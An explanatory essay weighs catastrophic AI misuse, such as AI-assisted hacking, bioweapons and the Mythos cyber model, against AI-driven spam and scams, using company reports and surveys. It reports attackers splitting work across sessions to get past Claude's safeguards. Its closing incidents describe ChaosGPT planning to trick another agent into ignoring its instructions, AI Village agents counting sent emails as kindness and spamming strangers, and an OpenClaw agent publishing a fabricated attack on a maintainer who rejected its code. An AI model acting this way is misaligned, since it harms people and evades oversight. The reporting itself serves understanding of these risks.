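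In the third, a group in northern Yemen asked for software to steer a guided rocket and missiles, one with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres. The group ran several copies of Claude at once. One wrote code, another did research and a third checked the first one's work. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but the group hid its purpose and divided the work between sessions so that no single conversation revealed the plan. It then test-fired a rocket. The test seems to have failed, because within hours the group asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group put a working weapon into use, but the group had already built simulation tools that don't need Claude.

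These cases support the claim about labour more firmly than the claim about skill. The activist could already build scanning tools, and Anthropic notes that the people in its weapons cases had expertise and hardware before they turned to Claude. The best example of a novice is a criminal in the 2025 report who had only basic coding skills but used AI to make ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) and sold it. This is still very different from Amodei's argument, which is about untrained people committing mass killings.

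All of this evidence comes from one company, which chose its most notable and novel cases and sees only what people do with its own models. Bengio and colleagues drew on a wider range of security reports and were more cautious. They judged that AI's contribution to the recent growth in data theft appeared limited and probably secondary to other causes, though some of the attackers would probably not have acted without it. Their evidence ends in December 2025, before the activist's campaign and the rocket test.

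### A risk that caution doesn't remove

A careful person can delete a suspicious message but can't personally protect a power grid, or the computers of a company that holds their data. In one 2026 case, criminals whom Anthropic links to the ShinyHunters group got into systems at an airline that held tens of millions of passenger records. Other members broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its client organisations. The people in those files hadn't clicked on anything, and most had probably never heard of the supplier.

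People who hold this view see that as a reason for governments and companies to act on sinister tasks first, since advice to the public does so little against them. Individual caution reduces losses from scams, although a careful person can still fall for a good one, but it would do very little against an engineered disease until people knew it was spreading.

### Preparing before the evidence is complete

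Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma" over when to act. If they act early, they may adopt measures that don't work, but "waiting for conclusive evidence can leave societies vulnerable to potential risks". Bengio and colleagues don't recommend specific policies. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, makes a similar point in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*: "The capabilities—and risks—of AI systems can change very quickly."

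Some precautions have to be taken early. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), the developer can't recall them. Anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards and run the model where nobody is watching. Specialised biological tools are already widely available, and Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 of them that found only 3% had any safeguards.

In 2025 several AI companies released new models with extra protections because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. At Anthropic these include a *classifier*, a separate program that checks for weapons-related output and blocks it. Amodei says it accounts for close to 5% of the total cost of running some models, and he fears that competitors will drop such protections to save money. He wants laws to begin with transparency, and thinks it may soon be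 time for rules aimed specifically at biological weapons.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The most prominent precaution of 2026 was about hacking. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public. The model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their own systems before attackers had anything comparable. Early members included Microsoft, Google, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits, Quartz (2026) reported.

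Some people took this as confirmation of the danger. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy research institute IAPS, urged policymakers to treat such models as an urgent national security risk. Others suspected a company of advertising its product by calling it dangerous. Rob Wiblin, who had presented a video that helped raise the alarm, said in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that he was "50/50" on the question.

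In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute describes the model as a step up from earlier ones and reports a significant improvement in simulated attacks that take many steps. But the institute couldn't determine whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems, according to the journalist Tom Quinn.

The most thorough public review is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by the research group Epoch AI. It distinguishes finding a flaw in software from exploiting it, which means working out how to use the flaw, for instance to make the computer run an intruder's program. Much of the debate had treated these two skills as one.

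To measure exploitation ability, Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index and compared Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5). Epoch AI found two reasons why sceptics had thought the models were about equal. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos that was close to GPT-5.5, and several of the older tests were so nearly solved that they couldn't separate two strong models.

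It is less clear how much better Mythos is than older models at finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities made public was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer tool, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the AI tools the project had used before. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's advantage in finding flaws probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

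So the gain was real but uneven, and the lead was only about seven months, since a model that followed the earlier trend would have reached the same exploitation score around November 2026. The restriction was meant to allow time to repair important software, and seven months is long enough to repair a good deal of it, but the restriction couldn't keep the ability from others for long. Anthropic released the modestly stronger Mythos 5 in June, with safeguards. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) records that in October the company opened a wider scheme with three levels of access for qualified security professionals.

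Criminals did want such models. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian-speaking extortionist who attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model. Only one case in the report involved harmful use of a Mythos-class model, an attempt to copy its abilities by training another model on its output. This would be expected if the precautions worked, but the report wouldn't include people Anthropic hadn't caught.

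### Few people want to

Amodei thinks the best objection to the biological argument is that few people would want to carry out such an attack. A disease might infect the attacker, it can't easily be aimed at chosen victims, and it doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. Preparing it could also take months, and most of them lack the patience. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the average American mass shooter is a man in his mid-thirties with no special expertise or resources, and asks whether he would choose a bioweapon over bullets. If almost nobody would, there might be no attempt for centuries, even with ten million people capable of one.

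Amodei replies that ideological terrorists can be very patient, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were, and that a rare motive "only has to materialize once". Amodei would bet against an attack as soon as one becomes possible, but sees a serious risk over several years and millions of people. This rebuts the view that the danger is zero, but it doesn't establish how large the danger is, since a single success is enough for any catastrophe, including very improbable ones.

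Company records can't settle the question either, because intent is hard to observe. Anthropic's September report describes five cases of biological research that worried the company, including work on adapting bird flu to mammals. The users were scientists who had got round Anthropic's regional restrictions. Anthropic doesn't assert that any of them meant harm, and the same studies could help in preparing for a natural pandemic. But a skilled person who did mean harm could describe the work in the same way. These cases show that people want AI's help with dangerous biology, but they don't establish that anyone gave it a sinister task.

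### Laboratories and materials

Even with help from AI, someone planning a biological attack still needs equipment, regulated materials and the practical skill to carry out complex procedures. Some experts cited by Bengio and colleagues think these remain serious obstacles for novices. The Yemeni group met a similar obstacle when it moved from simulating its rocket to testing it physically. AI can help work out why a physical test failed, but people still have to build the next rocket.

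One reply is that the material barriers are lower than they look. Companies sell made-to-order DNA, and Amodei cites a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, warns that American rules don't require all private suppliers to check what they sell.

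However, that reply partly supports the objection. If attackers have to buy DNA, compulsory checks on DNA orders would stop some attacks, whether or not the attackers had used AI, without restricting anyone's chatbot. Amodei favours such checks alongside safeguards on models, because either could fail. Hacking has no comparable bottleneck, which probably helps explain why so many of the documented cases involve it.

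### Defenders have AI too

The organisations in Project Glasswing repaired software with the same model a criminal would have used to break into it. The curl result is encouraging for defenders because it suggests earlier tools had already found most of the flaws Mythos could find in curl. Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

Attackers do have some advantages. A criminal can use any tool that works, but a hospital or power company needs to know that a security tool is reliable before installing it, and Bengio and colleagues point out that no standard way of checking AI tools exists yet. AI can also save attackers time. In the past, once a security company learned to recognise a piece of malicious software, the attackers had to spend time writing another. A Russian espionage group described in Anthropic's September report gave that job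 to AI agents, which checked whether security products had detected its software and, if so, altered and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it.

Defenders can automate their work too, but finding a flaw protects nobody until users install the patch. Epoch AI expects that if abilities like those of Mythos became widely available, patching would have to be much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks. A big technology company with Glasswing access may manage that, but a small hospital running old equipment could remain exposed long after a patch was ready.

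## The case for putting bot spam and scams first

People who put bot spam and scams first think attention should go to harm that already exists and can be measured. Scams happen every day, and the victims can say how much they lost. The worst cases in the argument about sinister tasks, an engineered plague and a dictatorship that can't be removed, haven't happened. They also think "nuisance" suits unwanted advertisements but is too mild a word for scams, which can take a family's rent money.

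### Critics of speculative fears

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, supply much of the theory behind this view. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but over decades. If AI spreads in the same way, they argue, sudden catastrophes matter less than harms such as declining social trust and polluted information, which build up as people use AI for their own ends. They don't specifically rank spam first, but slop and scams fit both descriptions.

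In a 2024 article, Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire by counting past fires, but there are no past AI extinctions to count. The objection is weaker for hacking with AI, because there are now real cases. They published both pieces before Anthropic disclosed the extortion and espionage campaigns of 2025.

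Other critics focus on who is responsible. In 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had written a well-known critique of language models, responded to a public call to pause AI development. They urged regulators to address what companies were already doing with automated systems, including the spread of synthetic text and images. Some critics separately argue that fear of future disasters distracts people from present harm.

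### What scams cost

The most detailed recent survey is Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026). In January and February 2026, Gallup questioned 5,173 American adults from a panel it recruits mainly by random sampling. Forty-one percent reported at least one attempted scam a day during 2025, though respondents decided for themselves what counted as an attempt. Six percent, equivalent to about 15 million adults nationwide, said they had personally lost money to a scam that year.

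Gallup estimated total losses of about $68 billion by multiplying the share of adults who were victims (5.8% before rounding) by the adult population (267 million) and the average loss ($4,371). People reported losses of only $16 billion to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, in its 2025 financial year.

Most of that gap probably consists of scams that nobody reported to the government. Only 13% of the scams in the survey were reported to the FTC or federal law enforcement. That figure was 20% for scams costing $2,000 or more and 3% for those under $125, which helps explain how such a small share of scams could account for almost a quarter of the money. The FTC also counts somewhat different kinds of fraud, so the two totals would not match exactly even if every victim filed a report.

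The $68 billion estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of $33 billion to $114 billion. The median loss was $500, so a few very large losses account for much of the total. The estimate is based on about 300 victims, and one more victim who had lost $100,000 would add roughly $5 billion to it. Still, even the low end of the interval is twice the FTC's total. Gallup asked only about the costliest scam in each household and left out children, which makes the estimate too low if anything, although people can misremember how much they lost and when.

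The Stop Scams Alliance brought together the survey's funders, who include JPMorganChase, AT&T, Meta and Feedzai. Feedzai sells fraud detection, so it benefits from a high figure. The interests of banks and social networks are less obvious, because a high figure could also lead to demands that they refund victims or check their advertisers. Gallup published its calculation and the wording of the main questions, so readers can at least see where the figure comes from.

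Gallup counted any deception that made someone lose money, so the $68 billion is not the cost of bot spam or of AI. Victims said that 12% of the scams involved AI or a deepfake, though some may not have noticed it. The most common starting point was a purchase on a website (17%), followed by a phone call (15%). One woman who bought fraudulent airline tickets told Gallup that she had gone looking for them herself, so a better spam filter would not have helped her.

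Within those limits, the survey gives good reason to consider scams more than a nuisance. Of the people whose household lost money to a scam in 2025, 21% called the result a severe financial hardship and 25% a moderate one. In households earning less than $80,000 a year, the combined share was 58%. In two-thirds of the scams, the victim recovered nothing. Among respondents in affected households, 73% said the experience had harmed their mental health or wellbeing, including most of those who weren't the main victim.

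Other surveys' results are close to Gallup's on how often scammers contact people, but less so on how many people have lost money. U.S. News surveyed 1,252 adults in early 2026 and found that 46% received suspected scams daily and 23% had lost money to a scam in the past three years. Gallup's figure for losses was 24%, but it covered respondents' entire adult lives. U.S. News recruited its respondents through an online survey company, and people who take many online surveys may also encounter more scams.

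Definitions account for some of the other differences. In a January 2026 survey of 1,696 adults by AARP, an organisation for older Americans, 38% had experienced fraud, which could mean stolen information as well as stolen money. *Americans are inundated with suspected scams* (Thomson-DeVeaux, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC poll in which about three in ten had lost money or personal information. Between a quarter and two-fifths of American adults have therefore been victims, depending on whether losing information counts.

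### Why the messages keep coming

Spam is profitable even though almost everyone ignores it. A sender's profit is *N*(*pr* − *c*), where *N* is the number of messages, *p* is the share of messages that bring a paying response, *r* is the revenue from each response and *c* is the cost of sending one message. Sending is therefore profitable whenever *p* is greater than *c*/*r*. Above that threshold, each extra message adds to the expected profit, so the sender has an incentive to keep sending more.

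Advertising by post has a high *c*. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) quotes rough figures of $250 to reach a thousand people and a response rate of 2.15%. A million letters would cost $250,000 and bring 21,500 responses, or about $12 per response. At that price it makes sense to choose recipients carefully, which is unnecessary with email.

To measure *p* for spam, Kanich and colleagues secretly joined Storm, a large network of hijacked computers. They ran eight of the machines that passed orders from Storm's controllers to the computers sending the spam. In some of those orders, they replaced the links so that the spam led to harmless copies of the advertised websites. Over 26 days, almost 350 million of these emails advertised an online pharmacy. They led to 28 attempted purchases, which would have totaled $2,731.88 had the copied site taken payment.

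That makes *p* one in 12.5 million and *r* about $98. Spammers for hire reportedly charged a little under $80 per million messages, so *c* was about $0.00008. Dividing *c* by *r* gives a threshold of about one response in 1.2 million messages, roughly ten times the campaign's actual response rate. A customer paying that price would have spent about $28,000 to earn less than $3,000.

Storm kept sending pharmacy spam anyway. Kanich and colleagues suspected that the network's owners were also promoting the pharmacy and so didn't have to pay retail prices. With *c* close to zero, even one response in 12.5 million is profitable. The researchers had access to only about 1.5% of the network, and they estimated that the whole pharmacy campaign could bring in $3.5 million a year. They warned strongly against applying their response rate to other campaigns.

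The first row of the table below uses the 2008 figures. The other rows change some of these figures, and the new numbers are invented except for the $500, which is Gallup's median loss.

| Campaign of 350 million messages | Response rate | Revenue per million | Cost per million | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy spam at the retail sending price | 1 in 12.5 million | $7.81 | $80 | −$25,300 |
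| The same, sent by the network's owner | 1 in 12.5 million | $7.81 | $1 | +$2,400 |
| AI improves the messages at no extra cost | 1 in 1 million | $98 | $80 | +$6,100 |
| The AI text adds $100 per million | 1 in 1 million | $98 | $180 | −$28,900 |
| The same, but each victim loses $500 | 1 in 1 million | $500 | $180 | +$112,000 |

AI can raise *p* by making messages more convincing, but a modest rise isn't always enough to make a campaign profitable. In the Indiana University experiment, posing as a friend made a phishing message 4.5 times as successful. The same improvement would have taken the pharmacy campaign to one response in 2.8 million, which is still a loss at the retail price. The fourth row shows that if tailored text costs more to produce than it brings in, the sender is better off with the old message. The last row suggests that cheap AI text may be more useful for fraud than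 for selling pills, because each successful fraud brings in more money and so a lower response rate is enough.

Many scams also need a conversation, and AI could change the economics of scamming most by making that conversation cheaper. Suppose one in a hundred people who reply to a message eventually pays $500, so a reply is worth $5 on average. If paying a person to handle each conversation costs $6, the scam loses an average of $1 per reply, and more convincing messages only increase the loss by drawing more replies. If an AI agent can do it for 50 cents, the scam makes an average of $4.50 per reply and becomes profitable at any scale. These figures are hypothetical, however, and Gallup's 12% is too crude to show how far scammers have got.

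Spam also costs other people far more than it earns the sender. In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated that spam cost American companies and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide, or about $1 for every $100 of cost. The true ratio of cost to revenue was probably higher, because the estimate counts only American costs but worldwide revenue. In a draft from earlier that year, Reiley and Rao (2012) calculated that spam was about three times as wasteful as car theft by this measure. These figures are old, and they cover email spam rather than scams in general, so comparing the $20 billion with Gallup's $68 billion would not show growth.

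### How much of it is automated

Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago worked with the security company Barracuda to estimate how much of the spam email it had detected was AI-generated. By April 2025 the share was 51%, compared with 14% for emails that impersonate a colleague or executive to get a company to send money. At that point, criminals seem to have been using AI more for bulk mail than for targeted fraud. Both figures depend on the accuracy of the researchers' detector, because nobody can identify AI text with certainty.

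Counts of bot traffic are larger and harder to interpret. Another security company, Imperva, reported that automated programs produced 51% of web traffic in 2024 and that malicious ones produced 37%. The 51% includes the search-engine crawlers that Gorwa and Guilbeault warned about. The 37% covers programs that try stolen passwords or copy websites' content, and much of that activity never reaches a person as a message.

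The music service Deezer has better figures for its own platform because it scans every upload. According to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), people were uploading about 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day by June, more than half of all new music on the busiest days. The Decoder's *The flood of AI music* puts the number at around 10,000 in early 2025. Engadget's *Deezer will let listeners completely filter out AI music* (2026) reports that Deezer was still giving the 90,000 figure in October. By then Deezer had kept more than 42 million AI tracks out of its recommendations, according to Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026).

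Few people listen to these AI-generated tracks, which account for 1–3% of streams on Deezer. In 2025, up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, compared with 8% across the whole catalogue. Usually, the fraudster uploads songs and has bots play them to collect royalties. The fraudster no longer needs to worry about *p* in the spam formula, because the bots do the responding. A man in North Carolina pleaded guilty to collecting more than $8 million this way, with hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs. Royalties come out of a shared pool, so the money would otherwise have gone to other musicians.

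AI music still accounts for less than half of streaming fraud on Deezer. If AI tracks get at most 3% of streams and 85% of those are fake, then fake streams of AI tracks make up at most about 2.6% of all streams, or a third of the 8% that are fraudulent. This assumes that the 1–3% share, a 2026 figure, was about the same in 2025. Deezer pays nothing for streams it identifies as fake and sells its detection tool to other companies, so it has a reason to advertise both the problem and its success in handling it.

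### Work for volunteers

A company like Deezer can employ people to build a detector, but the maintainers of free software often have to read the slop themselves. The best-known case is curl, a data-transfer tool. In 2019 the project began paying bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting security flaws, and it ended them in January 2026.

The reports that curl received looked serious. They were long and technical, and many described a dangerous flaw and how to exploit it, but some cited functions that curl doesn't contain. Hackaday's *The curl project drops bug bounties due to AI slop* (2026) explains that a chatbot could write such a report in seconds, while a developer needed much longer to establish that the flaw didn't exist. In the talk *Don’t Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*, Daniel Stenberg, who created curl and leads the project, said that fewer than one in twenty reports were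 useful.

ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions* reports that seven submissions arrived within sixteen hours, and 20 in the first few weeks of 2026. That is a small number compared with ordinary spam, but somebody had to take each one seriously, because a tired developer might otherwise dismiss a real one. LWN's *The end of the curl bug-bounty program* quotes a post in which Stenberg described a "serious mental toll".

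He tried several other measures first. He asked people to declare on a form whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. Banning people didn't work, since they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked a little, according to LWN. The project finally stopped paying bounties, which cuts *r* in the spam formula. In its notice on the change, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed bounties for giving people too strong an incentive to "find and make up" problems.

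In the curl case, people submitted the reports, often hoping for a reward, and Stenberg sees people as the underlying problem. He also knows of more than a hundred good reports made with AI that led to corrections, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, so a rule against AI would have blocked real fixes. Ending the bounty also meant that honest researchers lost their payment.

### What filters leave

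Someone who puts sinister tasks first could accept nearly all of this and still say that filters catch most spam and that annoyance is not a catastrophe. The point about filters is a good one. Ferrara already considered the big email filters close to perfect in 2019, and AI tracks account for little of the listening on Deezer. If the remaining harm is a few seconds of irritation, an attack on one hospital could easily outweigh years of it.

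One argument for putting bot spam first is that filtering it is part of its cost. A filter that stops 99% of messages cuts the chance that any one message earns money to a hundredth of what it was. This ruins a sender who pays the retail price for each message, but a sender who pays almost nothing can send a hundred times as many and earn the same income. The recipient then sees as much spam as before, while the email provider has a hundred times as much to process. Kanich and colleagues report that filters led spammers to send more.

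Protection is also uneven. When Kanich and colleagues compared thousands of email domains (the part of an address after the @ sign), they found that some let almost no spam through, while many others seemed to have no effective defence. Each of these unprotected domains had few targets, but together they had a significant number. A large provider can spread the cost of a good filter over far more users than a small one can, which Reiley and Rao think is one reason a few companies now provide so much of the world's email. Email filters also don't stop phone calls or fake shops, where many of the scams in Gallup's survey began.

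The answer about annoyance is weaker if it relies on wasted time rather than stolen money. About 110 million American adults say they encounter scam attempts every day. If each of them loses ten seconds a day, the total is about 110 million hours a year. At $20 an hour, that time would be worth $2.2 billion, a small fraction of the $68 billion in direct losses. Ten seconds is a guess, but the figure would have to be about five minutes for the lost time to be worth as much as the stolen money. The case for putting this worry first therefore depends heavily on counting scams as part of it, because the rest is mostly clutter and the cost of cleaning it up.

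Counting scams also changes the comparison with catastrophe, because a single scam can do serious harm. Gallup's figures imply that more than five million adults live in households that suffered severe financial hardship from a scam in a single year. The argument therefore doesn't require a billion moments of irritation to add up to a disaster, which is reasonable to doubt. The harm from scams is still less than that of an attack that kills a million people, and the comparison depends partly on how likely such an attack is.

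Lost trust is harder to measure in money, and it harms honest people as well as victims. In the U.S. News survey, 77% had changed their online or financial habits because of scams, and 52% said they immediately delete suspicious texts or hang up on suspicious calls. Much of this caution is sensible, but some of the deleted messages must be genuine, and a bank or clinic then has to find another way to reach people. A woman who had lost money through a fraudulent advertisement told Gallup that she later found the necklace she wanted for her daughter on Etsy, an online marketplace, and was afraid to buy it. If the seller was honest, they lost a sale because of someone else's scam, and no estimate of scam losses includes that sale.

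## The case for treating them as one problem

Some people decline to rank the two worries because they see one problem behind both. They argue that a spammer and a saboteur use the same means and differ mainly in the goal they give the machine. Both can automate their actions at little expense, want to stay hidden, and often need a program to pass for a person, whether to sell pills or to get a password out of a hospital employee. Making those means harder to abuse should therefore reduce both kinds of harm.

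The idea that harmful AI tasks and bot spam are one problem is easy to agree with in general terms, but it is useful only if much of the harm depends on something other than the goal, and if some defences work whatever the goal is.

### An older argument about near and distant risks

Researchers had a similar dispute before ChatGPT, over whether to study the AI problems society already had or those that much more advanced systems might bring. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the divide a mistake. They argued that policies and collaborations for today's problems could affect what happens much later, and that people working on today's problems could use the other side's forecasting and contingency planning. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation between factions focused on near-term and long-term artificial intelligence*, had already suggested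 that the two sides would get more done by supporting safer designs and policies for both near-term and long-term AI than by arguing.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's examples of near-term issues are privacy and algorithmic bias, so their argument doesn't transfer directly to spam. Sinister tasks aren't simply a long-term issue either, since criminals have already used AI for extortion. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, offer a better tool. They point out that "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four separate matters: how advanced the AI is, when its effects arrive, how certain they are and how extreme they could be. Each is a matter of degree. Applied to the two worries, their scheme gives roughly this:

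| Problem | AI required | When the harm comes | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone and email scams | Current, or none | Now | Well documented | Severe for some households |
| Loss of trust in messages from strangers | Current, or none | Builds up over years | Partly documented | Widespread, hard to measure |
| Extortion of a hospital | Current | Now | Documented | Some deaths possible |
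| An engineered plague | Current or more advanced | Unknown | Speculative | Millions of deaths possible |

Extorting a hospital is a sinister task, but it differs from an ordinary scam mainly in the last column of the table, while the plague differs in nearly every column. It is therefore much easier to argue for a single problem with hacking than with biology.

Prunkl and Whittlestone also give an example of people arguing as members of camps. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni tried to rebut the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts didn't expect it soon, but Bostrom's argument didn't depend on it arriving soon. They actually disagreed about whether anyone could do useful work on the risk yet.

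All this advice seems to have had a limited effect. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers from AI ethics, which mostly studies present harms, and AI safety, which mostly tries to anticipate risks from AI's growing abilities. A language model scored how far each paper engaged with the other field. By its scores, 95.4% of the papers didn't engage, and only 59 seriously tried to bridge the two fields. This is less bad than it sounds, because a paper on biased loan decisions has no particular reason to discuss superintelligence.

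Roytburg and Miller (2025) found in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that 83.1% of collaborations on papers stayed within one field. But 51% of authors with at least two papers in the study's collection had used vocabulary from both fields. Many researchers apparently do engage with both, though they seldom write papers with colleagues from the other field.

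Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend starting from shared problems, without trying to merge the communities or their values. *Bridging the gap* proposes a similar approach to policy, based on the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a rule but disagree about the reasons for it. For instance, someone who hates spam and someone who fears sabotage could both support a rule that AI agents must identify their operators, without agreeing on which danger matters more.

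The two problems may also be causally linked. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) hypothesizes that many smaller disruptions could interact and weaken society until a triggering event caused a collapse it couldn't recover from. Spam could contribute modestly. If years of fake alerts have taught people to delete messages from their power company, they may also delete a real warning during an attack on the grid. Nobody has shown that this happens on a dangerous scale. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that harms from everyday AI use deserve sustained attention although they are less visible than catastrophes, but it presents its scenario as an illustration, not as evidence.

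Real incidents are a better test of how much the goal matters. Three well-known ones began with very different goals.

### ChaosGPT

Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) describes what happened after a user gave Auto-GPT a list of goals in early April 2023 that included destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality. Auto-GPT is a free program that has a language model break a goal into steps and carry them out. The user chose "continuous" mode, in which the program runs until it has finished the job.

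The system, which its user called ChaosGPT, searched Google for the most destructive weapons and found a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It then posted on Twitter to attract followers interested in such weapons. It also started a second agent, running on the older GPT-3.5 model, to do more research. The second agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT planned to trick it into ignoring its instructions, but failed and went back to searching Google.

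When Vice reported on the campaign against humanity, it had produced two tweets, on an account with 19 followers. Nobody was held responsible because it had harmed nobody, and Vice identifies the person behind it only as a user of the software. Someone on Auto-GPT's discussion server commented "This is not funny", but Vice's reporter thought it was, at least for now.

### AI Village

Sage, a non-profit, has run a public experiment called AI Village since April 2025. It gives language models from several companies their own computers, a group chat and email accounts, and sets them a new goal every so often. On 22 December 2025, the goal for its ten agents was to "do random acts of kindness".

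AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the project's own record, reproduces the full instruction, which was quite careful. The agents were to perform as many acts of kindness as possible, for a variety of people, and an act would count only if the recipient confirmed appreciating it. But the agents mostly checked that Gmail had displayed its "Message sent" notice and that the email was in the Sent folder, which didn't show whether anyone had wanted the thank-you note.

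They sent hundreds. By Christmas Day the running total of "acts" was 157, according to a language model's summary, which AI Digest warns may contain errors. The summary mentions one confirmed warm reply, from someone with a chair-caning business.

One of the emails went to Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, used the project's logs to reconstruct how it reached him. An agent running on the model Claude Opus 4.5 found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a change to Go's code, which reveals the author's email. Six minutes later, it had written six paragraphs of gratitude, sent them and started considering whom to thank next. Pike wrote a furious public reply, saying he couldn't remember having been so angry.

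The harm was small. People lost some time and were evidently quite irritated. Guido van Rossum, who created the language Python, wrote "Stop," and Dan Abramov, another programmer, told the agents that spamming people was not a kindness.

Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, answered for it publicly. The day after Pike's email, the project told the agents to send no more unsolicited messages, and Binksmith admitted that this should probably have happened sooner. The project had already had a warning when, under an earlier goal, agents sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most of those emails contained errors, and many reached no one because the agents had made up most of the addresses.

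Willison argued that the real fault was letting agents email strangers without a person reviewing the messages first, and he objected to the project treating errors as the issue.

### MJ Rathbun

OpenClaw let almost anyone run this sort of experiment at home. It is free software that connects a language model of the user's choice to messaging services, a memory, a scheduler and the tools on a computer. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agents of Chaos* that, by default, it prompts the agent every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs doing. A file called SOUL.md sets the agent's personality in plain English, and the agent can rewrite that file.

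Moltbook, the forum for such agents, registered 2.6 million of them within weeks. Jack Clark of Anthropic browsed it on 1 February 2026 for the newsletter essay *Into the mist* and found cryptocurrency scams alongside posts about treating the model Claude as a god. Bots and people were hard to tell apart there too, and one early study estimated that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity.

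The operator of an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun gave it a helpful task, which was to find and fix bugs in scientific software, submit the fixes, and blog about its work. The agent submitted one fix to matplotlib, a widely used tool for drawing charts in Python. Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib volunteer, closed the submission because the project requires a person who understands each change. The volunteers had also set that task aside for beginners to learn on.

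Shambaugh describes what happened next in a series of posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent looked through Shambaugh's past contributions, searched the web for personal information and published an article accusing the volunteer of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy. The article stated invented details as fact. The agent then linked to it in the matplotlib discussion with the comment "Judge the code, not the coder" (quoted in Willison, 2026). It published a second hostile post and later an apology.

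The article persuaded some readers. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments online took the agent's side. Within days, he was the victim of a second AI fabrication. The news site Ars Technica covered the affair with quotations he had never written, and admitted that an AI tool had made them up.

The operator eventually came forward anonymously. By their account, which Shambaugh reproduces, they supervised the agent very little. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack, the operator told it to act more professionally. The agent's SOUL.md described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down, but also not to be an asshole. The operator kept the agent running for six days after the article appeared and hasn't explained why.

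Not everyone believes that the agent acted alone. Shambaugh, the victim, makes an informed guess of 75% that it wrote the piece without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a person was only pretending to be an agent. The main evidence for autonomy is how fast the work was done during a continuous 59-hour stretch of activity. Shapira and colleagues give some reason for doubt, since their own OpenClaw agents rarely acted on their own initiative and kept asking for instructions, even when told to be autonomous. But MJ Rathbun's operator had explicitly told it to schedule its own work and not to ask.

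### What mattered besides the goal

The goal alone did not determine the harm in these three cases. ChaosGPT had the worst goal, but MJ Rathbun did the most damage, with a goal at least as respectable as AI Village's. AI Village also did some harm, even though its goal was harmless.

Capability explains part of this. ChaosGPT and MJ Rathbun could both search the web and publish text, but ChaosGPT produced two silly tweets in 2023, while MJ Rathbun published a researched attack in 2026 that persuaded strangers. A newer model would also get further with a destructive goal, as the extortion and espionage cases show.

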